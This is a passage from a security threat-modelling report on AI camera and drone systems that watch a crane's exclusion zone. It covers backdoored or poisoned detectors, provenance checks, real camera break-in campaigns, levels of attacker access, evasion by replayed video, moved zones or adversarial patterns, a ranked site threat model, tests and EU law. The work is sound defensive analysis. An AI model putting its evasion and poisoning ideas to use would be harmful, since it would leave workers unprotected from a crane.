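Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean pictures is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign pictures, and in most cases the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. A supplier who trains a downloaded model on 20,000 site pictures may remove more of a backdoor, but these experiments did not test that. Fine-tuning also doesn't remove poisoned pictures from the original training set, so they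 can poison the next version.

#### Tracing data and weights to their source

Since no scanner finds every trigger, the supplier also needs to know where the data came from. A provenance record can list each picture's camera and capture time, the person or model that labelled it, and every later change to the label. For each trained model, it can list the starting weights and the exact set of training pictures. The supplier should store a digest of each file so that it can detect later changes.

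With such records, the supplier can limit how much any one source contributes. In the staged example, capping each camera at a twelfth of the training set keeps the attacker's ten minutes a day below 0.2% of the total. The records also make repair possible. If an engineer finds five strange frames from one camera, all from the same time of day, the supplier can remove that camera's other frames from that time and identify every model trained on them.

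Provenance does not show that a picture is harmless or a label correct. For labels, the supplier can ask a second contractor to annotate a random sample. If the first contractor changed labels in 1% of the pictures, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

However, the sample would contain only about three false labels on average, and three missing boxes look like ordinary mistakes. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30, enough for the supplier to compare error rates between contractors and check whether the unlabeled workers have something in common, such as the object they are carrying.

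A matching digest proves that downloaded weights are the ones the developer published, but it doesn't prove that the developer's training was clean. Abbasi and colleagues recommend auditing the weights and checking hardware integrity, because an attack on the parameters may leave no trace in the training data. The supplier can also use the building site's fixed cameras to film workers with the umbrellas, boards, signs and tools common there. If the detector misses people beside one of these objects much more often than a detector trained on separate data does, the supplier can start by examining the training pictures that contain that object.

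## What access attackers have to deployed networks

Replaying video, altering a detector's weights or corrupting its training data requires access that outsiders normally lack. Reports of break-ins show how much of that access attackers have obtained. Most of these reports concern ordinary security cameras, but a safety system that uses the same cameras, recorders or remote-access services shares their weaknesses.

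### Operation CameraSwarm

The most detailed account, *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) by the security company Hunt.io, describes how a single operator compromised more than 14,500 cameras made by Dahua, a large Chinese manufacturer, between 17 June and 22 July 2026. Hunt.io learned of the campaign because the operator had left a server's working directory open to the internet. On 23 July, the company copied 2,616 files from that directory, including tools, logs and command history.

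| Route into the camera | Cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords | 12,324 | 85% |
| Authentication flaws disclosed in 2021 | 1,923 | 13% |
| Dahua's relay service | 283 | 2% |

The published total of 14,530 is the sum of these rows, so it includes a camera twice if the operator reached it by two routes. The first row is a count of internet addresses, and several devices can share one address.

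Guessing passwords rarely works on any one camera. In one evening, the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times and succeeded on 0%, 0.044% and 0.38% of them, or about 210 cameras at best. That rate is enough for an attacker who can use any camera, but guessing is unlikely to give access to the camera above a particular exclusion zone unless its password is weak.

Hunt.io found one unusual password on eleven devices at different addresses, and two others on ten devices each, which suggests that an installer had set the same password for many customers. If the building site's supplier also reuses passwords, a break-in at another of its customers could expose all twelve of the site's fixed cameras.

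Dahua had corrected the 2021 flaws by October of that year, but the 1,923 cameras had never received the update. About 1,660 of them were in folders that the operator had labelled as Ukrainian. The operator added an account to each camera. This account survives a change of the administrator's password and, on most firmware versions, a factory reset, so an owner who notices the break-in cannot lock the intruder out by changing the password.

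The third route is through Dahua's relay service, which lets owners watch their cameras from their phones. A camera behind a home or office router usually has no public address, so a stranger cannot contact it directly, but an app can reach it through the relay using its serial number. The serial numbers follow a predictable pattern, and the attacker guessed them.

According to the operator's records, 89.4% of working serial numbers led to an open channel that required no login. Dahua points out that controlling a camera reached this way still takes valid credentials or one of the 2021 flaws. By Hunt.io's count, guessed passwords opened 85% of the cameras, which is evidence against its own conclusion that the campaign's scale depended less on cracked passwords than on devices that required none.

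It is unclear how many of these cameras were used for safety monitoring. The largest single set of compromised devices came mostly from consumer internet connections in Mexico and Vietnam, and it included video recorders and door intercoms.

In October 2026, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) warned of break-ins through the same relay service. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026), the intruders gained access to video, changed settings and created accounts. The agency did not disclose who the intruders were, when they broke in, or how many devices they entered. It told owners not to rely on serial numbers staying secret, as Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* also reports.

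#### Exposed cameras and attempted attacks

Some counts of exposed cameras are much larger than the counts of break-ins. The internet-scanning company Censys found more than a million cameras in Europe that anyone can reach online, and at least 87,000 of them, or one in twelve, had known flaws, according to iPress.ua's *У Європі виявили 87 000 вразливих IP-камер, якими може скористатись розвідка рф* (2026). The 87,000 figure is a minimum because a scan for known flaws does not detect weak passwords, which attackers used to get into most of the CameraSwarm devices.

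Attempted attacks are even more numerous. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* cites 67 million attempts in 2025 across UK networks against cameras made by Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer. It also describes nine days of attempts against Hikvision devices in Ukraine in autumn 2026. GreyNoise, the company that observed the attempts in Ukraine, could not confirm that any had succeeded. One person with a scanner can make a very large number of attempts, as shown by the 55,000 addresses tried for about 210 cameras.

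### What intruders did with the cameras

Most known intruders wanted to watch through the cameras. The CameraSwarm software took still pictures through the cameras it entered, discarded those that were both dark and featureless, and sent the rest to a messaging channel along with the logins. It also skipped parts of the internet where the local time was outside business hours, perhaps to get pictures in daylight. Another program converted the logins into a format that Dahua's management software can import. Hunt.io believes with moderate confidence that the operator meant to pass the access to someone else.

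States have used cameras to follow military movements. The Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB describes a Russian military intelligence campaign that collected still images and metadata. The campaign targeted more than 10,000 cameras, 81% of them in Ukraine, though not all of these were necessarily compromised. Security Management's *Joint Advisory Warns of Russian Campaign* reports that more than 20 agencies issued the warning, and that the same military unit had attacked logistics and technology companies involved in delivering aid to Ukraine.

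States have also used compromised cameras in the Middle East to assess damage and correct the aim of missiles, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS cites research by the company Check Point, which found a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel and the Gulf states when fighting with Iran began and links the attempts to Iran. NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) reports that hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites.

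The case closest to a public-safety network is that of Tehran's traffic cameras. *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei* (Kharade, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Israeli intelligence had access to nearly all of them for years. One camera showed where the bodyguards of Iran's supreme leader parked, and on the morning of the strike that killed him, hacked cameras helped to confirm that he was there. The account relies on unnamed officials. If it is accurate, intruders stayed in a large municipal system for years without using it to raise or suppress an alarm. They had good reason not to interfere, since they needed the cameras to keep working for surveillance.

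In November 2026, other intruders seeking money entered 13 organizations through camera-management software from the Taiwanese company GeoVision (Help Net Security, *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations*, 2026). They interfered with antivirus software on Windows computers and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The affected computers that the security company Huntress examined ran an April 2024 version of the GeoVision software with three serious flaws. GeoVision had published a warning about these flaws seven months before the attacks.

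Huntress also investigated several break-ins in September and October 2026 that started from a different camera-management program. The attackers used the program to get into business networks, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks* (2026). Huntress could not confidently identify the vendor or determine how the attackers had compromised the program.

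These intruders could probably have done much more to the cameras. The computer that manages the cameras often receives their video too, so someone who controls it may be able to change what the operator sees. If the intruders had broken into the computer in the building site's office, they could have silenced the siren, though they were looking for processing power to mine cryptocurrency. Their mining program might also have delayed the alarm by accident, because it would have competed with the detector for the processor.

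### Four levels of access

Reports often call a camera "hacked" whether the intruder saw one picture or took over the device. For safety monitoring, it helps to separate four levels of access.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Evidence from deployed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Watch live or stored video | Widespread, with thousands of cameras in one campaign |
| Changing settings | Add accounts, redirect the video, alter how the camera works | Documented in several cases |
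| Replacing video | Show the detector and the operator a false scene | Flaws that could allow it, but no use in these incidents |
| Replacing the model | Install a detector that misses chosen objects | Flaws that could allow it, but no use in these incidents |

Besides the cases in CERT-UA's notice and the extra accounts in CameraSwarm, intruders also changed settings in two small cases. SecurityWeek's *Russia Hacked Residential Cameras in Ukraine to Spy on Air Defense* describes a camera on a balcony in Kyiv that intruders took over and set to stream to YouTube. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that a poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the language of the camera over his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. The recorded cases lean towards careless intruders, because one who had left the language alone might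 have gone unnoticed.

Access to settings alone may let an attacker cause a missed danger. A fixed camera that runs its own detector may store the outline of the exclusion zone, the confidence threshold and the address for alerts. An intruder could move the zone by two metres, raise the threshold or send the alerts elsewhere. Signed frames and adversarial training would not help, because the detector would still be working as designed on genuine video. The incident reports do not describe such a change. A supplier could detect one with little effort by comparing each camera's settings with a stored copy every day.

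The evidence for the third level shows only what attackers could do. TechRadar's *Hackers are targeting security flaws in CCTV cameras* reports attacks, detected by GreyNoise, on expensive motorized cameras, some of which watch machinery in factories. The flaws would let an attacker view and manipulate the video or disable parts of the camera, but the article describes no case of an attacker replacing the video. The car and intersection experiments, in which researchers inserted false frames and erased pedestrians, remain the better guide to what an attacker could do by replacing video.

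To replace the model, an attacker must be able to run new software on the device that hosts it. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in Dahua cameras that gave an attacker full control and let unsigned software past the firmware's integrity checks. Dahua released patches in July 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Dahua Camera flaws allow remote hacking. Update firmware now*. An attacker with such control would still need a substitute detector that is in the format the camera's chip accepts and behaves normally enough to go unnoticed, so stopping the alert program takes far less work.

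Some attacks take a camera offline without giving the attacker any of these four kinds of access. Kaspersky, a security company, found that anyone could remotely restart several Intelbras cameras, which stopped the video for about a minute. That is long enough for a worker to cross an exclusion zone. Repeating the attack could keep a camera offline indefinitely without any warning to the owner, according to InfoCity's *«Лаборатория Касперского» помогла устранить уязвимость в камерах видеонаблюдения Intelbras* (2026). Intelbras has since fixed the flaw. The timer suggested against overload attacks would also detect this outage if it runs on another device.

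These incidents all involve fixed cameras, recorders and the computers that manage them, so they are weak evidence about drones. The building site's drone connects to its operator by radio and flies for only part of the day, so an internet scanner has less to find. It is still exposed through the ground computer and, if the manufacturer stores flight logs or video online, through the operator's account. An intruder in either might get the camera's pictures without contacting the drone.

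### Access from the site itself

Attackers can exploit some camera flaws only if they are already on the camera's local network. Cybernews' *TP-Link Tapo camera flaw lets hackers seize full control* reports that researchers at the security company OPSWAT combined two such flaws to take complete control of two TP-Link home cameras. A third such flaw could let an attacker disconnect a camera from its wireless network. TP-Link has released fixes, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaws against real owners.

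A requirement for local access protects a building site less than a home. The subcontractor in the running example has no login for the cameras, but the site office may give everyone the Wi-Fi password. If the cameras are on the same network, the subcontractor has the local access that the TP-Link flaws require, which made those flaws look harmless. Putting the cameras on a separate network would prevent the Wi-Fi password from giving that access. A threat model should therefore record separately whether an attacker has a camera login and whether they can reach the cameras' network.

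Attackers can physically interfere with a camera without network access, and people who object to cameras have done so openly. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators pointed laser pens at cameras. In 2023, opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles cut the cables of some enforcement cameras and stole others. These attackers wanted to disable the cameras and did not mind if the operator noticed. The subcontractor who wants one entry to go unreported has to be more discreet, but could turn a camera slightly, let dirt build up on the lens or park a lorry in front of it. A foreman would probably mistake any of these for ordinary disorder.

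### Learning from an identical device

Even in a black-box attack, the attacker can often buy the same type of camera or drone. They can then try to extract its model, find out how its software resizes images, and test a pattern thousands of times in private. FlyTrap's white-box version and the acoustic attack on gimbals can both start with such a purchase.

An attacker who buys a camera gets the manufacturer's standard software. If the building site's supplier has retrained the detector or chosen another architecture, the attacker has to rely on attacks developed on the purchased camera also working on the deployed one. The purchased camera also lacks the site's zone map, its confidence threshold and the number of frames that its alarm rule requires. A camera stolen from the scaffold might hold all of these, but the theft would alert the site.

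To find out whether a pattern works on the real system, the attacker needs feedback. An outsider gets very little of it. Suppose the subcontractor wants to be 95% confident that a printed jacket sets off the siren in fewer than one entry out of five. If entries are independent, that takes 14 silent entries in a row:

0.8^14 ≈ 0.04, whereas 0.8^13 ≈ 0.055.

A jacket that triggers the siren only 10% of the time still has a 0.9^14, or about 23%, chance of producing 14 silent entries in 14 tests. Each test requires entering the crane's exclusion zone, which is dangerous, and a foreman may see it. The siren may also be silent because someone switched it off or because the system sent the alert to an operator's screen.

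An intruder who can view the cameras has a much easier task. The footage shows the exact camera angle, the light at each hour and the clothes workers wear, all of which the intruder can use to compute a patch. The attacker in the car-roof experiment had such pictures. That advantage is less unusual than it seemed, since the CameraSwarm operator had comparable access to thousands of cameras. Some monitoring systems also draw the detector's boxes on the video or keep a log of alarms. An intruder who can see either learns how the model responded to each test, so the attack is black-box only in that the intruder lacks the model's weights.

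An attacker who has broken into a camera to collect footage may also be able to change its settings, which is simpler than printing a computed pattern on a jacket. The pattern makes most sense for an attacker who can only view footage, or who fears that changing a setting would leave a record.

### Do real attackers use adversarial machine learning?

None of the incidents described here involved a computed pattern, a falsified sensor signal or a poisoned model. Drivers control part of what a number-plate reader sees and have a financial reason to fool it, but the familiar methods are copied plates, tinted covers and dirt. A copied plate works even when the model reads every character correctly, because the fine goes to someone else.

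In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use case studies from industry to argue that attackers on working systems mostly rely on simple tactics rather than gradients, the pixel-by-pixel calculations behind most adversarial patches. They also argue that researchers should include an attack's cost in the threat model. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the assumptions behind common attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. Each of the threat models they studied applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers would seldom have.

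Attackers got into most of the CameraSwarm devices by guessing passwords, and into most of the rest by exploiting flaws whose patches were nearly five years old. An attacker who can get in this way has no reason to spend weeks designing an adversarial pattern to fool a detector.

Intrusions by spies and cryptocurrency miners are weaker evidence of what an attacker with a different goal would do. These intruders gain nothing when a detector overlooks a worker. Their simple methods show what it takes to obtain images or computing power, but little about how someone would try to cross an exclusion zone unseen. That person could use simple methods too, such as blocking the camera's view, borrowing a login or carrying a plain board in front of the body, but security companies rarely collect reports of these.

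#### Whether such attacks would go unrecorded

Adversarial attacks may happen without anyone recording them. Hunt.io, Huntress and GreyNoise examine servers, computers and network traffic, where a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern leaves no trace. A successful evasion triggers no alarm, and anyone who later finds the missed worker in the footage is likely to blame an ordinary detector error. Even the compromise of 14,530 cameras was discovered through the operator's own mistake.

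How much the silence proves depends on the chance q that someone recognizes and reports an attack. If n attacks take place independently, the probability that none appears in any report is

(1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that an attack is reported, is 50%, five attacks would all go unreported only 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that such attacks are rare. If q is 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of an empty record after nearly 300 attacks. q is probably higher for a network break-in than for a pattern on clothing, but nobody has measured it for either. Because attacks may go unreported, the record cannot rule them out. But this is not evidence that they happen, since the same reasoning could explain the lack of reports of almost any undetectable attack.

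A supplier could raise q with little work. When a person is found in footage that triggered no alarm, an engineer can run the stored frames through a second detector with a different architecture. If the second detector easily finds the person in every frame, the engineer has reason to examine what the person was wearing or carrying.

#### Whether they are getting cheaper

CameraSwarm shows how quickly a difficult technique becomes routine. Hunt.io traced parts of the toolkit to at least six other developers. One program began with comments in Spanish, and successive copies show someone translating it into Russian and improving it. The attempts on Hikvision devices in Ukraine used a ready-made template for a public scanner. None of these attackers had to discover a flaw. Researchers also publish code for computing adversarial patches, so future attackers will not have to derive the method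 from a formula.

A password list or an old security flaw works on every camera of the same make, wherever it is installed. An adversarial patch is harder to reuse because it has to suit the detector, the viewing angle, the light and the number of pixels the target covers. The difference is smaller where many suppliers install the same published detector unchanged, and larger where each site retrains its own model or uses a different architecture.

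AI coding tools can help someone adapt a published exploit to another camera's firmware or connect a patch-generating program to a new detector, which could make both kinds of attack easier. The camera campaigns described here don't provide a measure of this effect, because Hunt.io's account of the toolkit is about code that people had written and shared. Someone attempting a patch attack would still have to print the pattern, carry it past a site supervisor and find out whether it works.

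At nearly every point of access on a building site today, an attacker with ordinary skills has better options than a computed pattern. They can guess a password or move the monitored zone, for example. These simpler attacks are cheap to defend against, but if suppliers blocked them, attackers might try to manipulate the image instead.

### Attackers and their means

A method that is trivial for one attacker can be impossible for another. The table lists the position each attacker usually starts from, but positions can change. A worker who learns the wireless password can become a network intruder, and a state can recruit the worker or pressure the supplier. "Feasible" means that the attacker has enough access for the attack, whether or not anyone has carried it out on a safety system.

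| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Feasible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The scene, from public ground; perhaps a low camera | The make of the camera, if it is visible | Bright light into the lens; covering or cutting a camera within reach; carrying a board or a printed pattern, with no way to check that it works |
| Worker on site | The scene every day; masts and cables; often the site's wireless network | Blind spots, routines, when the siren sounds | All of the above; turning or dirtying a camera; misleading signs; slow attempts to influence the training footage |
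| Neighbour with equipment | A line of sight from private ground; perhaps the edge of the wireless network | An identical camera or drone to practise on | Dazzling or carefully timed light; sound against a drone, at an unproven distance; radio interference only after getting far closer than next door |
| Network intruder | Cameras, recorders or the management computer | Live and stored video, settings, perhaps the alarm log | Spying; taking cameras offline; changing zones or alerts; replacing video or the model with enough control of the right device |
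| Supplier or its contractor | Firmware, weights, training data, labels, updates, installation passwords | Full knowledge of the model and its alarm rule | All network attacks; poisoned data or a backdoored model, delivered to every site at once |
| State | Any of these positions, several at a time, for years | Purchased devices, specialist staff, long observation | Any of these attacks; the campaigns on record consist almost entirely of watching |

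## A threat model worked through for one site

The site manager cannot defend equally against every attacker, so a threat model has to set priorities. Suppose the twelve fixed cameras send their video to a small computer in the site office, which runs the detector. The drone runs its own copy of the detector and reports by radio. When the system finds a person in the exclusion zone, a siren sounds and the crane operator decides whether to stop the crane.

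### Losses to prevent

The main loss is an injury because nobody stopped the crane in time. To meet that deadline, the alarm must sound within

t_alarm ≤ d/v − t_operator − t_crane

of a person's entry. Here d is the distance from the edge of the zone to the path of the load, v is the person's speed, and the last two terms are the times that the operator needs to react and the crane needs to stop. Suppose d is 7 metres, the operator takes 2 seconds and the crane 1.5. A worker walking at 1.4 metres a second reaches the load's path after 5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds for the alarm. Someone running at 3 metres a second gets there in 2.3 seconds, less than the operator and the crane need between them. No camera system could protect that person.

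Two other losses can lead to the same injury: the crew stops trusting the siren, or a camera loses its view without anyone knowing. The threat model leaves out theft of materials and spying on workers, except where they cause one of these losses.

### Trust boundaries and entry points

A trust boundary is a place where signals, data or software pass from people the site does not control to equipment it relies on, so each one is a possible entry point for an attack.

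| Boundary | What crosses it | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Scene to camera | Light, sound, radio waves | Anyone in view or close by |
| Cameras and drone to office computer | Video, timestamps, alerts | Anyone on the site network or near the radio link |
| Internet to site network | Remote viewing, settings, updates | Anyone with a login or a way past an unpatched flaw |
| Outside data to supplier | Labels, public pictures, downloaded weights | Contractors and strangers who publish data |
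| Supplier to site | The finished detector and its software | The supplier's staff, or an intruder in its update server |
| Office computer to crew | Siren and alerts | Anyone who can mute or ignore them |

The last row is easy to forget because no computer is under attack there. A muted siren still defeats every safeguard before it.

### Five attackers

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
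| Worker | Take a short cut through the zone without a record | Blind spots and routines, but not the model | The scene and the masts, every day |
| Thief | Steal equipment without appearing on video | Where the cameras are | The fence, and cameras within reach |
| Network intruder | Hide people from the alarm and from anyone watching the screens | Live and stored video | The video links or the office computer |
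| Contractor | Plant a fault that an accomplice can use later | The model and how the supplier trains it | Training pictures, labels and weights |
| Activist | Make the crew mute the system | When the siren sounds | Public ground beside the site |

The worker's easiest method is to walk behind a parked lorry or turn a camera slightly. Either puts him in danger, and a turned camera also leaves his colleagues unprotected until somebody straightens it. Neither leaves anything unusual in the alarm log, but a foreman may see him, or a program may detect that the camera's picture no longer matches a stored reference view.

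A thief can cover a lens or shine a lamp into it, and will probably come when the crane is idle. This endangers people if the camera is still covered when work starts the next morning. A picture that turns black or white is easy to detect within seconds.

The network intruder can deceive both the detector and the people watching only by replaying footage of the empty zone. If the intruder only needs to keep the siren silent, moving the zone's outline is easier. Either method could hide a worker from every camera the intruder controls. Signed, timestamped frames would expose the replay, and the daily settings check would reveal the moved outline.

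The contractor's easiest method is to delete the labels of people who appear beside a chosen everyday object, as in the umbrella experiment. Every site that installs the detector is then exposed, and the supplier will notice only if an independent test includes that object.

An activist can set off false alarms with only a life-size picture of a person, held where a camera will place it inside the zone. Everyone hears the alarms, but the crew loses trust in them gradually, and this may become apparent only when nobody reacts to a real entry.

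### Ranking without invented probabilities

The ranking considers harm first, then ease, then the chance that someone notices.

| Scenario | Worst plausible harm | Ease | Noticed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker crosses unrecorded | Death | Easy | Perhaps never | High |
| Activist causes false alarms | Death, once the crew ignores the siren | Easy | Alarms at once, lost trust slowly | High |
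| Intruder replays video | Death | Moderate | Perhaps never | High |
| Contractor supplies poisoned model | Death, at several sites | Hard | Perhaps never | Medium |
| Thief blinds camera | Theft; death only if the crane is working | Easy | At once, if the system checks for it | Low |

Four of the five scenarios can easily end in a death, so the ranking depends mostly on how easy each attack is. The worker comes first because he already has everything he needs. The activist's method is just as easy, but it harms someone only if the crew stops reacting and a person then enters the zone. Intruders have often gained access to cameras, but no known incident involved replayed video. The contractor could do the most damage, but few people hold that position and the motive is less obvious. Without a loss-of-view alarm, the thief would move up to medium.

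Probabilities would look more exact, but they would rest on guesses. Suppose a worker crosses unrecorded between 1 and 50 times a year, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 crossings ends in an injury. That gives 0.0001 to 0.05 expected injuries a year. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a poisoned model causing one injury is between 0.00001 and 0.01. The ranges overlap, so which scenario ranks first depends on the figures chosen. Scoring the categories from 1 to 3 and multiplying the scores has a similar flaw, since nothing shows that "hard" is three times as hard as "easy".

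The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for connected products, defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood, but does not require the likelihood to be a number. The site should use counts where it can, such as false alarms per shift or camera outages per month.

### How changes to the system alter the ranking

If the drone follows people, the thief's rating rises from low to medium. The operator would probably send the drone after a trespasser, who could then lead it away from the exclusion zone just by walking. A patterned umbrella like the one in FlyTrap might also draw the drone close enough to be captured, or make it hit someone standing nearby. The threat model therefore needs to include a collision between the drone and a person as a loss.

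If footage is used for retraining, the contractor's rating rises to high, because every update is a new opportunity to attack. The worker and the intruder also gain some influence over the training data, though checking labels by hand can limit it. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for GuardAI's drone footage, in which annotators used a tool that predicts labels and then inspected every batch.

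If the alarm stops the crane automatically, the activist becomes the top-ranked threat, because each false alarm halts work immediately and gives the crew a stronger reason to bypass the system. The intruder's task also becomes easier, because a crude replay is enough when there is no operator to fool. But an automatic stop also benefits safety by removing the operator's 2 seconds. The system then has 3.5 seconds to sound the alarm instead of 1.5, so it can wait for more frames before deciding. The crane's engineers would have to check that a sudden stop does not set the load swinging.

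### Testing the whole system

A detector's mAP does not show whether the crane would stop in time. In a system test, people enter the zone and engineers count the entries that trigger no alarm and those that trigger a late one. The crane must be locked off during this test, so engineers can measure its stopping time separately, with nobody in the zone.

| Scenario | Set-up | What counts as a failure |
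|---|---|---|
| Worker | People enter from every side, by day and night, some carrying boards or pipes. In some runs a lorry blocks one camera or a tester has turned it slightly | No siren within 1.5 seconds |
| Activist | A tester enters unannounced, after shifts with few false alarms and after shifts with many | The operator takes more than 2 seconds to give the stop command, or someone has muted the siren |
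| Network intruder | An engineer replaces one video feed with a recording of the empty zone, then every feed that covers the point of entry | No siren within 1.5 seconds and no earlier warning of false video |

Each test also needs comparison entries with no board, blocked camera or false feed. Otherwise the team cannot separate the effect of the attack from the system's normal misses.

If entries are independent, the team needs 59 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 for a rate below 1%. Repeating the same walk in the same light would give much weaker evidence, because those entries would not be independent.

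The activist test measures the crew's response to the siren as well as the equipment's performance. If the siren gives ten false alarms on each of 22 working days and one person enters the zone that month, only one alarm in 221 is genuine, so a crew that ignores the siren would be right more than 99% of the time. The testers should not create extra false alarms to study this effect, because that would teach the crew to ignore the siren. They can instead compare shifts that already have different false alarm rates.

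For the contractor, the supplier can add the earlier check, which uses common site objects, to the worker test. If the check finds no problems, that is weaker evidence against a backdoor than against a blind spot, because the backdoor's trigger may not be among those objects.

### Controls that do not depend on the model

A fence with a monitored gate guards against the worker, the intruder and the contractor, because it keeps people out even when the detector misses them. It also slows the runner whom no alarm could save. If opening the gate sounds the siren through separate wiring, an intruder who has broken into the office computer cannot silence it. But a fence suits only a fixed zone, and crews sometimes prop gates open.

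Overlapping views help when a lorry or a lamp blocks one camera. The second camera should look from a clearly different direction and use a separate link, so that one intruder or one broken cable does not disable both.

A loss-of-view alarm should report a black, white or frozen picture, a changed view, and a camera or computer that has stopped responding. Deciding how to respond to the alarm is harder. Stopping the crane whenever a camera fails is safest for anyone in the zone, but it lets an activist halt the site by shining a lamp at the camera. Continuing as normal leaves the zone unwatched. A reasonable compromise is to pause the lift until a person with a radio is watching the zone.

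That person needs a manual stop that bypasses the office computer. So do workers near the crane, who may see a danger that the cameras miss.

The cheapest further control is a walk-through before each shift. With the crane locked off, someone enters the zone from each side and checks that the siren sounds. This would reveal a turned camera, a moved zone outline, a muted siren or a replay that is already running, but not a backdoor or an attack that starts after the check.

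### The risk that remains

With these controls in place, a worker could still climb the fence where only one camera has a clear view. An accomplice could carry a trigger that nobody tested. An intruder could start a replay after the walk-through. Someone who runs through a propped-open gate could reach the load before the crane stops. The controls are also not meant to stop a state that has recruited the supplier's staff.

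The site manager should accept these risks in writing or pay to reduce them. The team should repeat the analysis when the crane or a camera moves, when the supplier installs a new model, and after any missed alarm.

### How existing guidance compares

ETSI defines a threat as an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. The five scenarios fit this pattern, with the exclusion zone's alarm as the asset. ETSI also explains that a simple tree of threat types is not enough, because an attacker who wants to impersonate a legitimate source often has to intercept data first. The network intruder records the empty zone before replaying the footage, so a control at either step can stop the attack. The definitions help to describe a scenario completely, but ranking the scenarios still depends on local facts such as where lorries park.

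MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the US research organization MITRE. It is useful for finding gaps in a list of attack methods. It grew out of an earlier threat matrix, which Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) covered along with other frameworks in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*. They found little consistency between the frameworks and considered them hard to apply without substantial knowledge of machine learning security. General threat-modelling methods were also hard to apply, because they are abstract and need experienced security experts. A building contractor is unlikely to employ such people, which is a reason to start from losses that a foreman can judge.

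In 2021, researchers proposed modelling the threats to a drone by its state, from power-on through each mission mode. This helps show when an attack could happen, which a list of boundaries can miss. Someone can attach a device to the site's drone while it is on the ground, interfere with its view while it hovers, or mislead it as it lands. Fixed cameras have states too, including night mode, maintenance and restarting after a power cut. An attacker may prefer to act during a restart because operators expect a short gap in the video.

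For GuardAI, Mavroyiannos and colleagues collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees and narrowed them to 28 published standards and 4 drafts. Two of these matter most for this site. An ETSI report on security testing of AI says testing must go beyond single components, but it does not focus on integration with the rest of the system, which is what the site's tests of missed and late alarms check. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, the principle behind the monitored gate and the manual stop. One of the four drafts would set requirements for such functions and consider how security threats affect safety, but it has no voting date yet.

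The project chose two other standards for detailed study, both on the robustness of neural networks. Mavroyiannos and colleagues present the second as a source of testing techniques, although they list it as a methodology for formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. A proof that small pixel changes cannot hide a worker would be valuable, but it would not cover a replayed video or a turned camera.

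The GuardAI project removed pictures with strong motion blur before annotation as a quality measure. If engineers filter the test pictures the same way, they will not learn how the detector performs on pictures blurred by wind or by sound aimed at the gimbal.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, these duties cover products already on the market, but not a newly found flaw without evidence of malicious use. Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the duties continue after a product's support period ends, which matters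 for old cameras that stay on their masts.

The building company only uses the cameras, so it does not have to report under these rules. The supplier probably does if it sells the system under its own name, because the European Union then counts it as the manufacturer even if another company builds the product. The Act does not cover products certified under the EU's aviation law, so whether it covers the drone depends on the drone's certification.

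Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks for the product's intended use and surroundings, ship it with secure default settings, protect data and settings against manipulation, and normally fix flaws for at least five years. These rules address many of the weaknesses that camera intruders have exploited, but two exceptions are relevant to the site. A supplier and a business customer can agree on different default settings for a tailor-made product. The Act also does not expect automatic updates in industrial environments where they could disrupt operations, so someone on the site may still have to install each patch.

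Home security cameras belong to a class of "important" products that face stricter conformity checks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the class as products that protect consumers at home. A camera made for building sites appears to fall outside this class, even though a missed alarm there could lead to a death.

#### What the laws leave out about attacks on models

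The Cyber Resilience Act's list of security requirements does not mention adversarial patches, poisoned training data or backdoors. Its general requirement to protect data and programs from manipulation could cover altered weights, and the duty to check third-party components could cover a downloaded detector. But the required inventory of software components does not explicitly include training images or labels, where the contractor would plant the fault. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks in connection with high-risk AI.

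Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause errors. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It will apply to the building site's system only if that system is classified as high-risk. A system that stops the crane automatically is more likely to count as a safety component than one that only calls an operator, and the EU's machinery rules on reliable control systems may then apply too.

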